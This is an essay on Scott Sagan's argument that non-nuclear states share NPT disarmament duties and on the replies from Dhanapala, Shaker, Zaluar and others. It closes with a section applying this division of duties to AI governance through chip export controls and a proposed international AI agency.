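# Scott Sagan's "Shared Responsibilities for Nuclear Disarmament" and the division of duties in AI governance

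## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Sagan's case for shared duties

"Shared Responsibilities for Nuclear Disarmament" is an essay by the American political scientist Scott Sagan, published in the Fall 2009 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Sagan argued that states without nuclear weapons also have duties to help bring about disarmament, and that nearly all of them accepted those duties when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that bars the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2010 the Academy published seven replies, several of which objected that the duties are shared but far from equal. Sagan wrote only about nuclear weapons, but governments now face a version of the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI). They have to work out how to divide the work of containing a dangerous technology between the few states that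 lead in it and the many that do not.

### The treaty and the usual account of it

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, a secret Defense Department memorandum a month earlier had listed eight countries, including Canada, Italy and Sweden, that could probably build them within ten years. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the NPT when it opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970 with 46 parties. China called the treaty discriminatory and did not join. France also declined to sign but promised to act as though it had. Both joined in 1992, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

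The treaty now has 191 parties, or 190 without North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. The parties hold a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working. The conference that closed in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed text, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

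Sagan's argument is based on the wording of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, and every other party is a non-nuclear state. Under Article II, each non-nuclear state agrees not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek or receive help in making them. Under Article III, it also accepts safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article IV protects the "inalienable right of all the Parties" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided they keep to the ban on spreading or acquiring weapons.

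Article VI is a single sentence that commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race and bring about nuclear disarmament, and on a further treaty of general and complete disarmament. Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The departing state must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are.

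Diplomats and scholars usually describe the treaty as a trade. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who advised the US government on arms control from the Eisenhower years onward, gave a standard version in *Can Nuclear Proliferation be Stopped?* He called the split between haves and have-nots "obviously discriminatory" and wrote that, to make up for it, the non-nuclear states received a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise from the nuclear-weapon states to work in good faith towards disarmament. Granoff (2021), in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, quotes much the same account from Thomas Graham, who led the American negotiators at the 1995 conference. The best-known statement of the period, Obama's (2009) *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, also describes a trade. "The basic bargain is sound," he said. Countries with nuclear weapons would move towards disarmament, countries without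 them would not acquire them, and all could have peaceful nuclear energy.

Panofsky thought the bargain had two gaps. The nuclear-weapon states had accepted no timetable for disarming, and the non-nuclear states had accepted no limit on the kind of nuclear industry they could build. Enrichment plants can serve both energy and weapons, since most reactors run on uranium slightly enriched in the isotope U-235, most nuclear weapons need uranium enriched to around 90 per cent, and the same technology produces both. Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, pose a similar problem. A state with either kind of plant has what specialists call a latent capability, meaning that it has no weapon but could build one quickly. Panofsky pointed out that a state could reach this point without breaking any rule, then give notice and withdraw from the treaty.

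### Whom the articles bind

Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, called the usual account of the treaty "historically inaccurate and politically unfortunate". He thought it inaccurate because Articles IV and VI apply to every party, so all of them share responsibility for disarmament, not only the five nuclear-weapon states.

Sagan is right about the wording of Article VI, which places the undertaking on "each of the Parties". His companion essay, *Good Faith and Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations*, recounts the drafting history. Neither superpower wanted the NPT to mention other arms-control talks. India and Sweden wanted it tied to specific agreements, and proposed that it should not take effect until states had ratified a ban on nuclear testing. Mexico broke the deadlock by suggesting that all states promise to negotiate in good faith. Washington could accept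 this because a promise to negotiate is not a promise to reach agreement. This history slightly weakens Sagan's case for shared duties, because the countries that wanted disarmament language were pressing the two superpowers to act, and nobody in his account was worried that Sweden would fail to do its part.

The usual account has survived Sagan's criticism. In May 2026, the United Nations' summary of the treaty still assigned the Article VI duty to the nuclear-weapon states. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, has described the duty both ways. Its *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, last reviewed in 2024, attributes the commitment to disarmament to the five nuclear-weapon states, while its timeline, reviewed in 2025, attributes it to all parties.

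Sagan's larger complaint was political. He wrote at a time of unusual support for abolishing nuclear weapons, two years after four former American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had endorsed the idea in the *Wall Street Journal*. Critics had warned that states with latent nuclear capability might quickly build a bomb once the great powers had none, and that allies that relied on American weapons might build their own. They had also objected that nobody knew how to enforce a ban, and that in a crisis disarmed powers might race to rearm, with the winner tempted to strike first. Sagan accepted these worries as legitimate but argued that the nuclear-weapon states could not deal with them alone.

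Sagan argues that nuclear and non-nuclear states each need something from the other before they will finish their own part. A government deciding whether to scrap its last warheads will consider how many other states could produce one at short notice. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had warned of another 20 or 30 states in that position, and Sagan concluded that nuclear-weapon states would be unlikely to go to zero, or near it, in such a world. Other governments are asking non-nuclear states to accept limits on their nuclear industries and on their right to leave the treaty, and these states have little reason to agree if the nuclear powers can reverse their disarmament.

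Sagan's argument is persuasive about the last stage of disarmament but applies less to the early stages. The United States and Russia held many thousands of warheads when he wrote, and other countries' enrichment plants do not explain why the two could not hold far fewer.

### Energy, inspections and who pays

Sagan drew three conclusions from Article IV. One is that the right to nuclear energy is conditional. A state that seeks help in making weapons has given up its claim to civilian nuclear technology, at least for a time, and Sagan thought people too often forgot this in arguments about Iran. The IAEA's Board of Governors decides whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement. If the state does not correct a violation, the Board reports it to the Security Council, as it did with Libya in 2004 and Iran in 2006, and the Council decides how to respond.

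Sagan also wanted safeguards on the nuclear-weapon states' own plants. President Johnson had offered this in principle in 1967, with an exception for sites of "direct national security significance". Sagan asked the five states to reaffirm that inspections could eventually cover all their power, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to put one or more model facilities under advanced safeguards immediately. He saw the inspections as a form of equal treatment and as practice for when the five would no longer have nuclear weapons. He admitted that they were not needed to catch anyone, because a country with a military stock of plutonium and enriched uranium has no reason to steal from its power stations.

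The treaty's text supports Sagan's argument here less than he suggests. Article IV grants every party a right but does not place every party under inspection, and Article III requires safeguards only from non-nuclear states. Johnson's offer is a better foundation. Sagan also limited his own commitment to equality. Under a future treaty ending the production of material for weapons, he wanted the inspectors to come from nuclear-weapon states, at least at first, to restrict access to former weapons plants.

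The IAEA was short of funds in 2009 and expected to have more reactors to inspect. Some had proposed charging each country according to the number and kind of nuclear facilities on its soil. Sagan objected that this would put the whole cost on the host countries, although every state benefits when inspections work. He wanted all governments, including those with no nuclear power, to pay substantially more, and he would also have accepted contributions from industry and philanthropists. His proposal applies a principle of burden-sharing, the division among states of the costs and tasks a common goal requires, in which states pay because they benefit from inspections, whether or not they create the need for them.

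### What non-nuclear states owe under Article VI

Sagan thought the debate about Article VI had left out what non-nuclear states could do. He first proposed that nuclear and non-nuclear states both fund research into monitoring and verification, because governments will need much better methods if arsenals are to shrink to very low numbers. His model was the United Kingdom, which in 2008 invited the other four nuclear-weapon states to a technical conference on verification. It was already running test programmes with Norwegian government laboratories so that Norway and countries like it could later take a direct part in monitoring disarmament.

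The more demanding duty concerns sensitive fuel-cycle facilities. There were many schemes for having enrichment and reprocessing plants owned jointly by several states or by an international organisation. Many non-nuclear governments and some exporters objected that any constraint on national production would violate Article IV. Sagan placed the question under Article VI instead. On his reading, slowing the spread of latent capability would help make disarmament possible, so a state that has promised to negotiate towards disarmament has already promised to negotiate about these facilities.

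Sagan asked for talks but did not say that every state must accept the outcome. A non-nuclear government could therefore reject it, a freedom the United States also kept for itself in 1968. The limits would apply to both nuclear and non-nuclear states. In the companion essay, a review of George Perkovich and James Acton's study of abolition, Sagan agreed with them that non-nuclear states would probably refuse new restrictions unless the same rules applied to everyone.

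### Allies, other states and the first steps

Some non-nuclear states rely on extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's threat to use its weapons in defence of an ally. In September 2008 the US secretaries of energy and defence, Samuel Bodman and Robert Gates, gave this as a reason to keep the arsenal, since allies who lost the protection might want nuclear weapons of their own. Sagan answered that "nuclear umbrella" can mean two different policies. The United States could promise to use nuclear weapons first if necessary, even in response to a conventional, chemical or biological attack on an ally, or it could promise to use them only in response to a nuclear attack. He preferred the narrower promise, introduced after consultation, and doubted that it would cause the proliferation that Gates and Bodman feared.

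Sagan therefore asked allies to stop requesting reassurance about threats that nobody finds credible. Kissinger had made the same complaint to NATO in 1979, when he told the Europeans that they kept asking the United States to "multiply assurances that we cannot possibly mean". Sagan said allies that still feared a conventional, chemical or biological attack should develop their own conventional forces and defensive systems, and he counted this as part of their Article VI commitment. This is a strange duty, because a state would be serving disarmament by arming, under an article that also commits it to negotiate *general* disarmament. Sagan seems to have assumed that nuclear weapons are so much worse than other weapons that replacing them with tanks and missile defences counts as progress, and his reasoning works only if that is true.

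Sagan made a milder request of non-nuclear states outside the American alliances. At review conferences, these states regularly demanded that the nuclear powers make their pledges not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states legally binding. He wrote that it "would be helpful" if the states making this demand spent as much time condemning governments caught breaking their promises not to develop chemical or biological weapons. The two issues are connected because fear of chemical and biological weapons is one of the standard excuses for threatening nuclear first use.

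Sagan still placed the "major responsibility" for shrinking the role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine on the governments of the nuclear-weapon states. He wrote that the United States and the others should take the first steps to rely less on these weapons, as Obama had promised in Prague. Sagan harshly criticised American habits that stood in the way. During the 2008 primaries, Hillary Clinton and Christopher Dodd had criticised Obama for ruling out nuclear strikes on al-Qaeda targets inside Pakistan, a US ally. In May 2009, the head of US Strategic Command, General Kevin Chilton, declined to rule out nuclear retaliation for a cyber attack.

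### Leaving the treaty, and taking disarmament back

North Korea had shown how Article X could fail. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and announced in 2003 that only one day of the notice period remained. Sagan proposed that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance. If a state withdrew after the IAEA had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, the Council would treat the withdrawal as a threat to international peace and security, which would allow it to impose sanctions or authorize force. He wanted suppliers to sell sensitive facilities only under safeguards that would continue if the buyer left the treaty, and with a "return to sender" clause requiring a departing state to close the plant and return the technology and material. He also wanted non-nuclear states to more uniformly support resolutions and sanctions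 against violators such as North Korea, Iran and Syria, at the IAEA and in the Council.

Article X gives states a right to withdraw, but Bunn and Timerbaev thought its language also gave other states some say. They argued that because a departing state must explain its reasons, the Security Council and the other parties may judge whether those reasons are adequate. But the Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five nuclear-weapon states, so the penalty would depend on the governments whose own disarmament is in question.

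The Xinhua report *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026) describes a statement of 12 November in which Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the NPT and to build the "necessary" deterrent. Two months earlier, the IAEA had voted to send the question of Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. If Iran now gave notice of withdrawal, it would do so after a finding of non-compliance, which is the case Sagan's resolution was meant to address.

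Sagan proposed that non-nuclear states accept limits on leaving the treaty in exchange for disarmament that is hard to reverse. He conceded that it could not be made irreversible, because former nuclear-weapon states would keep their expertise and would be "more latent" than anyone else. He hoped monitoring would be good enough to detect any state that began to rearm, so that each would hold back for fear of the others following. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, had objected that this counts on a "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom". Sagan replied that a world with many nuclear arsenals would need just as much wisdom, and that the consequences of lacking it would be worse.

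That reply works if the alternative to abolition is a world with many nuclear-armed states, which is how Sagan framed the choice. It is weaker if the existing order can continue. He counted eight or nine nuclear-armed states in 2009. The Arms Control Association's 2025 timeline lists nine, with nearly 30 states technically able to join them.

### Judging the United States

In the companion essay, Sagan asked whether the United States had kept its Article VI promise. International law has no agreed definition of good faith, so he used one from American contract law. The *Restatement of the Law of Contracts*, a digest that US courts treat as persuasive but not binding, ties good faith to "the justified expectations of the other party" and counts "evasion of the spirit of the bargain" as bad faith.

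Sagan looked to the treaty's review conferences to find out what other countries could justifiably expect. In 1995 the parties agreed to complete a test-ban treaty by 1996, hold early talks on ending the production of weapons material, and make systematic cuts in arsenals. In 2000 they agreed on thirteen practical steps, including early entry into force of the test ban, preservation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and better means of verification. The American ambassador said there was "no doubt" that his government would seek to move forward on them. The Bush administration then withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed an arms treaty with Russia that had no verification provisions, and announced it would not ask the Senate to ratify the test ban. At the 2005 conference its officials would not discuss the thirteen steps, although the European Union's non-nuclear members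 and a group of seven states including Brazil, Ireland and South Africa pressed them to honour the commitments. Ambassador Christopher Ford later complained of "disarmament compliance fetishism".

Sagan accepted Ford's legal point that no legislature had ratified the steps and that they did not bind anyone as a treaty does. But he judged that refusing to discuss them had disappointed justified expectations and evaded the spirit of the bargain. He did not accuse individual diplomats of bad faith, since under the *Restatement* a party can violate the duty of good faith while believing itself in the right. He advised the United States to admit that it had not met all its objectives and to work out new steps with the others. Obama promised in Prague to pursue ratification of the test ban "immediately and aggressively", but by 2025 the United States had still not ratified it.

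The same test gives weaker support to what Sagan asked of non-nuclear states. None of the commitments he quotes from 1995 or 2000 concerns civilian enrichment or reprocessing, so it is hard to say that the nuclear-weapon states were justified in expecting talks on the subject. The thirteen steps provide some basis for joint research on verification. The duty to negotiate over the fuel cycle rests on Sagan's strategic argument and on a broad reading of "effective measures" in Article VI, but a government that wanted its own enrichment plant could read those words more narrowly.

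## The reply that nuclear-weapon states owe most of the work

In 2010 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences republished Sagan's essay with seven replies, in time for that May's review conference. The Academy hoped to break a routine in which the "have-nots" complained about slow disarmament and the "haves" answered that they were already doing everything prudent. One of the seven respondents was British. Three came from Germany, Turkey and Japan, non-nuclear states that the United States protects with its nuclear weapons. The other three came from Sri Lanka, Egypt and Brazil, non-nuclear states without that protection, and they objected most.

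### The elephant and the ant

In *Common Responsibilities in the NPT*, Jayantha Dhanapala asked whether an elephant and an ant can share responsibility for the jungle they live in. He raised the same question about climate change. Industrial countries caused much of it, while the Maldives, whose people live from fishing and tourism, may lose their islands to the rising sea. He thought it would be odd to tell both that they share responsibility for the remedy. Under the principle that "the polluter pays", he argued, the nuclear-weapon states have the main responsibility for getting rid of nuclear weapons.

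Dhanapala conceded that Article VI binds every party. He said its drafters had "deliberately blurred" an earlier idea, from a 1961 UN resolution sponsored by Ireland, that the nuclear powers had the primary obligation. But he argued that non-nuclear states had already done their part by creating regional zones free of nuclear weapons and sponsoring disarmament resolutions at the UN. He thought the nuclear-weapon states and their allies owed more because they were able to do more.

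He also had a grievance about the 1995 conference that made the NPT permanent, over which he presided. Supporters of the extension had argued that only a permanent treaty could assure disarmament. The parties agreed to the extension, but he saw no major effect on the arsenals afterwards. He noted that a state can lose access to civilian nuclear technology if the Security Council finds that it has broken the treaty, while a nuclear-weapon state that neglects Article VI suffers no penalty. Article IV also asks parties that can afford it to help developing countries with nuclear technology. Developing countries had complained for decades that richer members of the IAEA steered its money to inspections instead of this help, even for projects in farming and medicine.

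Dhanapala thought Sagan was asking the wrong countries for more. "An inherently discriminatory treaty cannot be strengthened by further discrimination," he wrote. He saw no logic in restricting the right to leave the treaty in order to encourage disarmament, since one could equally argue the reverse. But he agreed with Sagan on some specific measures. He accepted the "return to sender" idea in principle and called it logical to ask every state to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

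The pollution comparison works well for warheads, which a handful of states built, but less well for enrichment plants. A state without nuclear weapons that builds an enrichment plant adds to the common risk, and a polluter-pays rule would hold it responsible too. Dhanapala ended by saying that without weapons there would be nothing to proliferate, but Sagan was worried about a world in which the weapons are gone and many states can still make them.

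### What the World Court said in 1996

Dhanapala relied heavily on an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly had asked the judges whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. They added, unanimously, that states are obliged to pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. This is more than the United States thought it had accepted in 1968.

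The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar, in *A Realistic Approach to Nuclear Disarmament*, stressed that the judges from all five nuclear-weapon states had joined in the vote. He also read the opinion as settling an old dispute by establishing that nuclear disarmament need not wait for general disarmament. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and the American ambassador Christopher Ford rejected this one in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), calling the court's comments on the article legally ill founded and useless for judging compliance.

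Dhanapala wrote that the opinion makes it "abundantly clear" that the nuclear-weapon states have special responsibilities. The sentence the judges voted for does not mention those states, and their reasoning says the obligation formally concerned all 182 states then party to the NPT. The opinion supports Dhanapala on what is owed, because it requires a result, but its wording on who owes it is closer to Sagan's.

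### Enrichment, withdrawal and money

*Shared, But Not Equal Responsibilities* is by Mohamed Shaker, a former Egyptian ambassador who had written a three-volume history of the NPT's negotiation. He agreed that disarmament should be a joint effort but thought the nuclear-weapon states "definitely bear more responsibilities", both for disarming and for sharing peaceful technology. He wanted non-nuclear states to press the nuclear powers, make proposals without waiting for them, and even have some role in talks between Washington and Moscow. He also agreed that non-nuclear states should help pay for inspections, provided the money did not come out of technical assistance, which was already short of funds.

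Shaker called the right to withdraw from the treaty a "safety valve" that should stay as it is. He thought a departing state should not have to return its nuclear equipment if the Security Council accepted its reasons for leaving, but that states that broke the treaty and then left should face penalties. Sagan's proposed Security Council resolution covered only these violators, so the two disagreed mainly about the return of equipment, which Sagan would have required of any state that left.

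Shaker's best evidence concerns enrichment. In 1968 William Foster, who led the American delegation at the Geneva negotiations, told the Senate that enriching uranium or stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would not violate the ban on making nuclear weapons, so long as the work was under safeguards. In judging the United States, Sagan had asked what other parties could justifiably expect. A non-nuclear government that read Foster's testimony could justifiably expect to run a safeguarded enrichment plant without interference.

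In *The Common Project of Nuclear Abolition*, the German political scientist Harald Müller shared Sagan's aim of moving enrichment and reprocessing plants out of national control. He had served on an IAEA expert group that studied the question in 2005, and he helped negotiate its conclusion. The group found that a binding rule allowing only multinational plants would change the scope of Article IV and so "change the 'bargain' of the NPT". States could agree to this, but Müller thought non-nuclear states would do so only if the rule applied to everyone and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps to disarm. A verified treaty ending the production of material for weapons might have to come first.

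By this standard, the nuclear-weapon states' existing offers were "untenable", because those states proposed to guarantee fuel services to others while keeping their own industries under national control. Müller and Shaker also opposed Sagan's plan for a separate body of inspectors from nuclear-weapon states, and wanted the IAEA to do the inspections. Müller suggested that the agency could set up a special office, staffed by inspectors from those states, for the most sensitive former weapons plants. This would protect the same secrets without creating another institution that divides countries into two classes.

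In *Shared Responsibilities, Shared Rights*, Zaluar went further. He praised most of Sagan's essay but rejected the claim that the right to nuclear energy is conditional. He read "inalienable" literally and argued that a state caught breaking its safeguards agreement is obliged only to return to compliance and reassure everyone else. He also found "several logical leaps" in the argument that non-nuclear states must negotiate over enrichment because the nuclear powers will otherwise be less likely to disarm. If making disarmament more likely were enough to create a duty, non-nuclear states would have to do whatever the nuclear powers found useful. He thought their only binding contribution was to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards.

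This is a strong objection to Sagan's legal claim, because a measure can help disarmament without anyone having promised it. Zaluar is less convincing when he says that capability does not breed proliferation and that governments should worry about intent instead. He observed that nobody worried about the nuclear industries of Canada or the Netherlands, because those countries had no reason to want a bomb, but a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build an enrichment plant.

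### The allies

The remaining respondents wrote about countries under American protection. James Acton, a British physicist, had taken part in the joint British and Norwegian work on verifying disarmament. Acton (2010), in *U.S. Allies and the Politics of Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, urged allies to talk to the United States about its nuclear doctrine and to discuss deterrence at the NPT's review conference. Allies usually talk to the United States about doctrine in private and avoid discussing deterrence at the conference.

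Mustafa Kibaroglu supported Sagan in *Turkey and Shared Responsibilities*. Turkey had joined virtually every non-proliferation arrangement, yet its Western allies had obstructed its plans for nuclear power stations because they feared it would build a bomb. Kibaroglu still thought Turkey should make a sacrifice of its own by asking the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from Turkish soil, without waiting for Russian cuts. He reasoned that a government that wants a Middle East free of nuclear weapons should clear its own territory first. He added that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan would have to act too.

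In *On Rethinking Extended Deterrence*, Yukio Satoh, a former Japanese ambassador to the UN, disagreed with Sagan about American first use. He thought the possibility of it remained essential to Japan's confidence while North Korea was building nuclear weapons and probably had chemical and biological ones. He also said that Sagan had misreported him. By his account, he had never recommended threatening North Korea with nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack, and had said only that Washington should leave the question open. By contrast, the governing parties in Germany, Müller's country, had just promised to seek the removal of American nuclear weapons from German soil. How much nuclear protection an ally can safely give up seems to depend a good deal on its neighbours.

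### Who goes first, and who owes more

Dhanapala warned against reading shared responsibility as equal responsibility, and Shaker put the same warning in his title. But Sagan had not said the duties were equal, and he had asked the nuclear-weapon states to take the first steps. The two sides actually disagree about how much those states must do before other states act, and whether non-nuclear states owe anything beyond what the treaty already requires.

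George Perkovich and Acton described the argument about timing in *What's Next?* (2009). They had urged nuclear and non-nuclear states to take simultaneous steps that would bring the world much closer to the point where abolition comes into view. Important non-nuclear states replied that they had already done more than the nuclear powers, which had carried out at most four of the thirteen steps agreed in 2000. Frank Miller, an American critic of abolition, pointed out that the nuclear-weapon states had steadily cut their arsenals while North Korea built a bomb. Bruno Tertrais, a French critic, doubted that leaders who called for disarmament ever raised it in person with a nuclear-armed counterpart.

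Perkovich and Acton answered that the main value of disarmament is in making the large majority of law-abiding states more willing to help enforce the treaty, rather than in impressing North Korea. Some leaders had explained privately that they stayed silent because they expected a more powerful government to dismiss them and had other business with it to protect.

Zaluar's 2009 essay contains a better answer about timing than the 2010 volume does. He proposed that nuclear-armed states first cut their arsenals from thousands of weapons to a few hundred, ratify the test ban and declare that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. Everyone could postpone the argument about going to zero until then. This fits Sagan's reasoning, because other countries' enrichment plants become a serious obstacle only when arsenals are very small. On this view, the nuclear-weapon states can do most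 of the early work without any new concession from other states.

The dispute about extra duties is harder to resolve, as Brazil's position shows. Its government insisted it would not sign the Additional Protocol until the nuclear-weapon states made much deeper progress, according to *Brazilian Responses to the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review* (2011). In a report to the next review conference, Brazil (2015) rejected the use of proliferation concerns as "a pretext to impose additional obligations" on states that had already given up the nuclear option. The critics are right that the treaty creates no such obligations, but Sagan is also right that disarmament may stall without them as arsenals approach zero. If both are right, the nuclear-weapon states will have to offer non-nuclear states something in return for accepting extra duties.

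### The record since 2010

Technical cooperation has gone much as Sagan hoped. In one exercise in the British and Norwegian project, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and British officials played the non-nuclear inspectors. The two countries later joined the United States and Sweden in similar work, and in 2014 the United States helped start a wider partnership on verification that drew in more than 20 governments. In 2019 Germany and France ran a practice dismantlement together. Even Dhanapala had called this kind of work relevant. But the participants practised on mock weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has yet signed a treaty that would let foreign inspectors watch it dismantle real warheads.

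The IAEA's fuel bank, which opened in Kazakhstan in 2017, is evidence for both sides. It holds low-enriched uranium for countries whose usual suppliers fail to deliver, so that they have less reason to build enrichment plants. An American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave $50 million, and non-nuclear states including Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates also contributed. Sagan wanted this kind of broad burden-sharing, including by philanthropists. However, countries can use the bank without giving up enrichment. Governments paid for an incentive but did not adopt a binding rule to give up enrichment, as Müller and Zaluar would have predicted.

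Non-nuclear states took their largest initiative in 2017, when 122 of them voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The United States had urged its allies to stay away from the negotiations, and Japan walked out after making a critical opening statement. The Japan Times' *The risk of entrapment by self-fulfilling nuclear prophecy* (2019) contrasted the treaty's supporters with about 30 countries that depended on American nuclear protection and had begun to fear losing it.

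Supporters of the ban have since worked on verification, a trust fund for victims and a UN panel to study the effects of nuclear war, according to The Loop's *Disarming deterrence and abolishing nuclear weapons*. This work supports Sagan's claim that non-nuclear states can do more than complain. It also supports Dhanapala's view of what their duties are, because these states chose to press the nuclear powers rather than offer new limits on their own industries. Allies of the nuclear powers also have some freedom. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes how states under the American nuclear umbrella have usually supported nuclear deterrence but have at times dissented.

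The record of the review conferences mostly supports the critics. The 2010 meeting agreed on a 64-point action plan. In 2015 the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected the final text over plans for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. The 2026 conference also failed. Brazil said at the 2022 meeting that a conference's success should be measured by whether it reduced the treaty's "original asymmetry" of rights and obligations, and by that measure none has succeeded since 2010. But the disputes that blocked the 2015 and 2022 texts were regional, so they are little evidence of whether a fairer division of disarmament duties would have produced agreement.

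The recent debate among American allies over acquiring nuclear weapons is bad news for almost every contributor to the 2010 volume. In *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) describes a seven-decade arrangement in which the United States offered protection and its partners renounced nuclear weapons, and says that its reexamination began during Donald Trump's first administration. Some Americans now suggest that a few more nuclear-armed allies might serve US interests. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) find that case "extremely weak". They argue that its supporters underestimate both the danger a country would face while building a bomb and how much managing the process would demand of the United States. The debate used to centre on South Korea but now includes Japan.

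Europeans have similar worries. Wilton Park's *Europe's nuclear future* (2026), a report on a British conference in September 2025, treats a complete American pivot to Asia as the most concerning prospect, partly because it might encourage European allies to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2010, by contrast, Müller wrote that the need for an American first-use guarantee in Europe had largely disappeared.

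These fears support Satoh's claim that allies' confidence was fragile. They do not refute Sagan's proposal for a narrower nuclear promise, because allies now doubt the American commitment to defend them, which he wanted to keep. They most weaken Zaluar's argument about intent. Japan has a large stock of plutonium and excellent engineers, and its peaceful intentions have long been the main reason not to worry about its capability. If those intentions depend on who governs in Washington, Sagan had good reason to care about capability.

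### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, has tried to turn this dispute into a discussion of who should do what. In *Common but Differentiated Nuclear Responsibilities*, Brixey-Williams (2019) took his central principle, differentiated responsibility, from the 1992 UN climate convention. Under this principle, all states share responsibility for the common goal, but their individual duties vary with their means and with how much they contributed to the problem. It combines Sagan's position with Dhanapala's. Brixey-Williams was surprised that the idea had not yet entered mainstream disarmament debate, although Dhanapala had made the climate comparison nine years earlier. He also cited the World Court's opinion as the source of a common duty, whereas Dhanapala had used it to show that the nuclear-weapon states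 have special ones.

Brixey-Williams starts with duties common to all states, such as protecting nuclear knowledge from misuse. Nuclear-weapon states also have "special" responsibilities, at a minimum for what only they can do, such as dismantling their own warheads. Non-nuclear states influence the political and legal conditions in which nuclear-weapon states make those decisions. Individual countries may have further duties because of their history. At a meeting in Tokyo in January 2019, Japanese officials and experts traced some of Japan's duties to the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and others to its reliance on American nuclear protection. Participants also proposed duties for every state, including agreeing on a timeframe for eliminating nuclear weapons and effectively controlling exports that have both civilian and military uses.

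BASIC held a similar meeting in São Paulo that November with Brazilian officials and academics, which it describes in *Nuclear Responsibilities and the Global Nuclear Order*. In *Nuclear Responsibilities*, Brixey-Williams and Wheeler (2020) then presented the approach as a cure for a "chronic culture of blame" that feeds mistrust and holds back disarmament. They want governments to consider how others see them and then work out new shared understandings of their responsibilities.

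This may improve the conversation, but it doesn't commit the nuclear-weapon states to specific duties, which is the hardest part. Brixey-Williams quotes a definition of special responsibilities as duties whose allocation states have "collectively agreed", but admits that the nuclear-weapon states' duties exist only in broad outline, so those states can define their duties for themselves. The climate convention came with a list of the countries that had to act first, but nobody has persuaded the nuclear-weapon states to accept an equivalent list of cuts and dates.

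## How AI proposals divide duties between leading states and the rest

Writers on AI have borrowed a great deal from nuclear history, but apparently nothing from Sagan's essay. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and its reference list does not include the essay. This is weak evidence, because the list does not show what those works cite. At least one of them cites Sagan, but it uses a 1994 work of his to support the point that states without a powerful protector may badly want powerful AI of their own. Searches of preprints and the open web also found no AI work that uses the 2009 essay, though they could easily have missed a citation in a book or journal. AI authors seem to have reached the question of shared duties mainly through the NPT itself and the example of the IAEA.

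AI proposals raise much the same question as nuclear disarmament about how to divide duties between leading states and the rest, since very few countries lead in the technology. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. These two are the frontier states, whose companies or government train the most capable models. All others are non-frontier states, including those that supply essential chips or equipment, such as the Netherlands and South Korea.

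Proposals for dividing duties between the leading AI states and the rest differ mainly in who restricts whom. The leading states and their allies might restrict everyone else and offer benefits in return. The other states might organise to restrict the leaders. Or all states might negotiate together and make access to AI part of the deal.

### Access in return for restraint

Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item of nuclear equipment under joint export controls has between 6 and 59. He proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would use this chokepoint.

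Each country would first regulate its own AI developers, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before any very large training run. A new International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common safeguards and check whether countries followed them. Members of the Agreement would then export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could qualify later. It could not avoid the rule by stockpiling chips, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within months or a few years.

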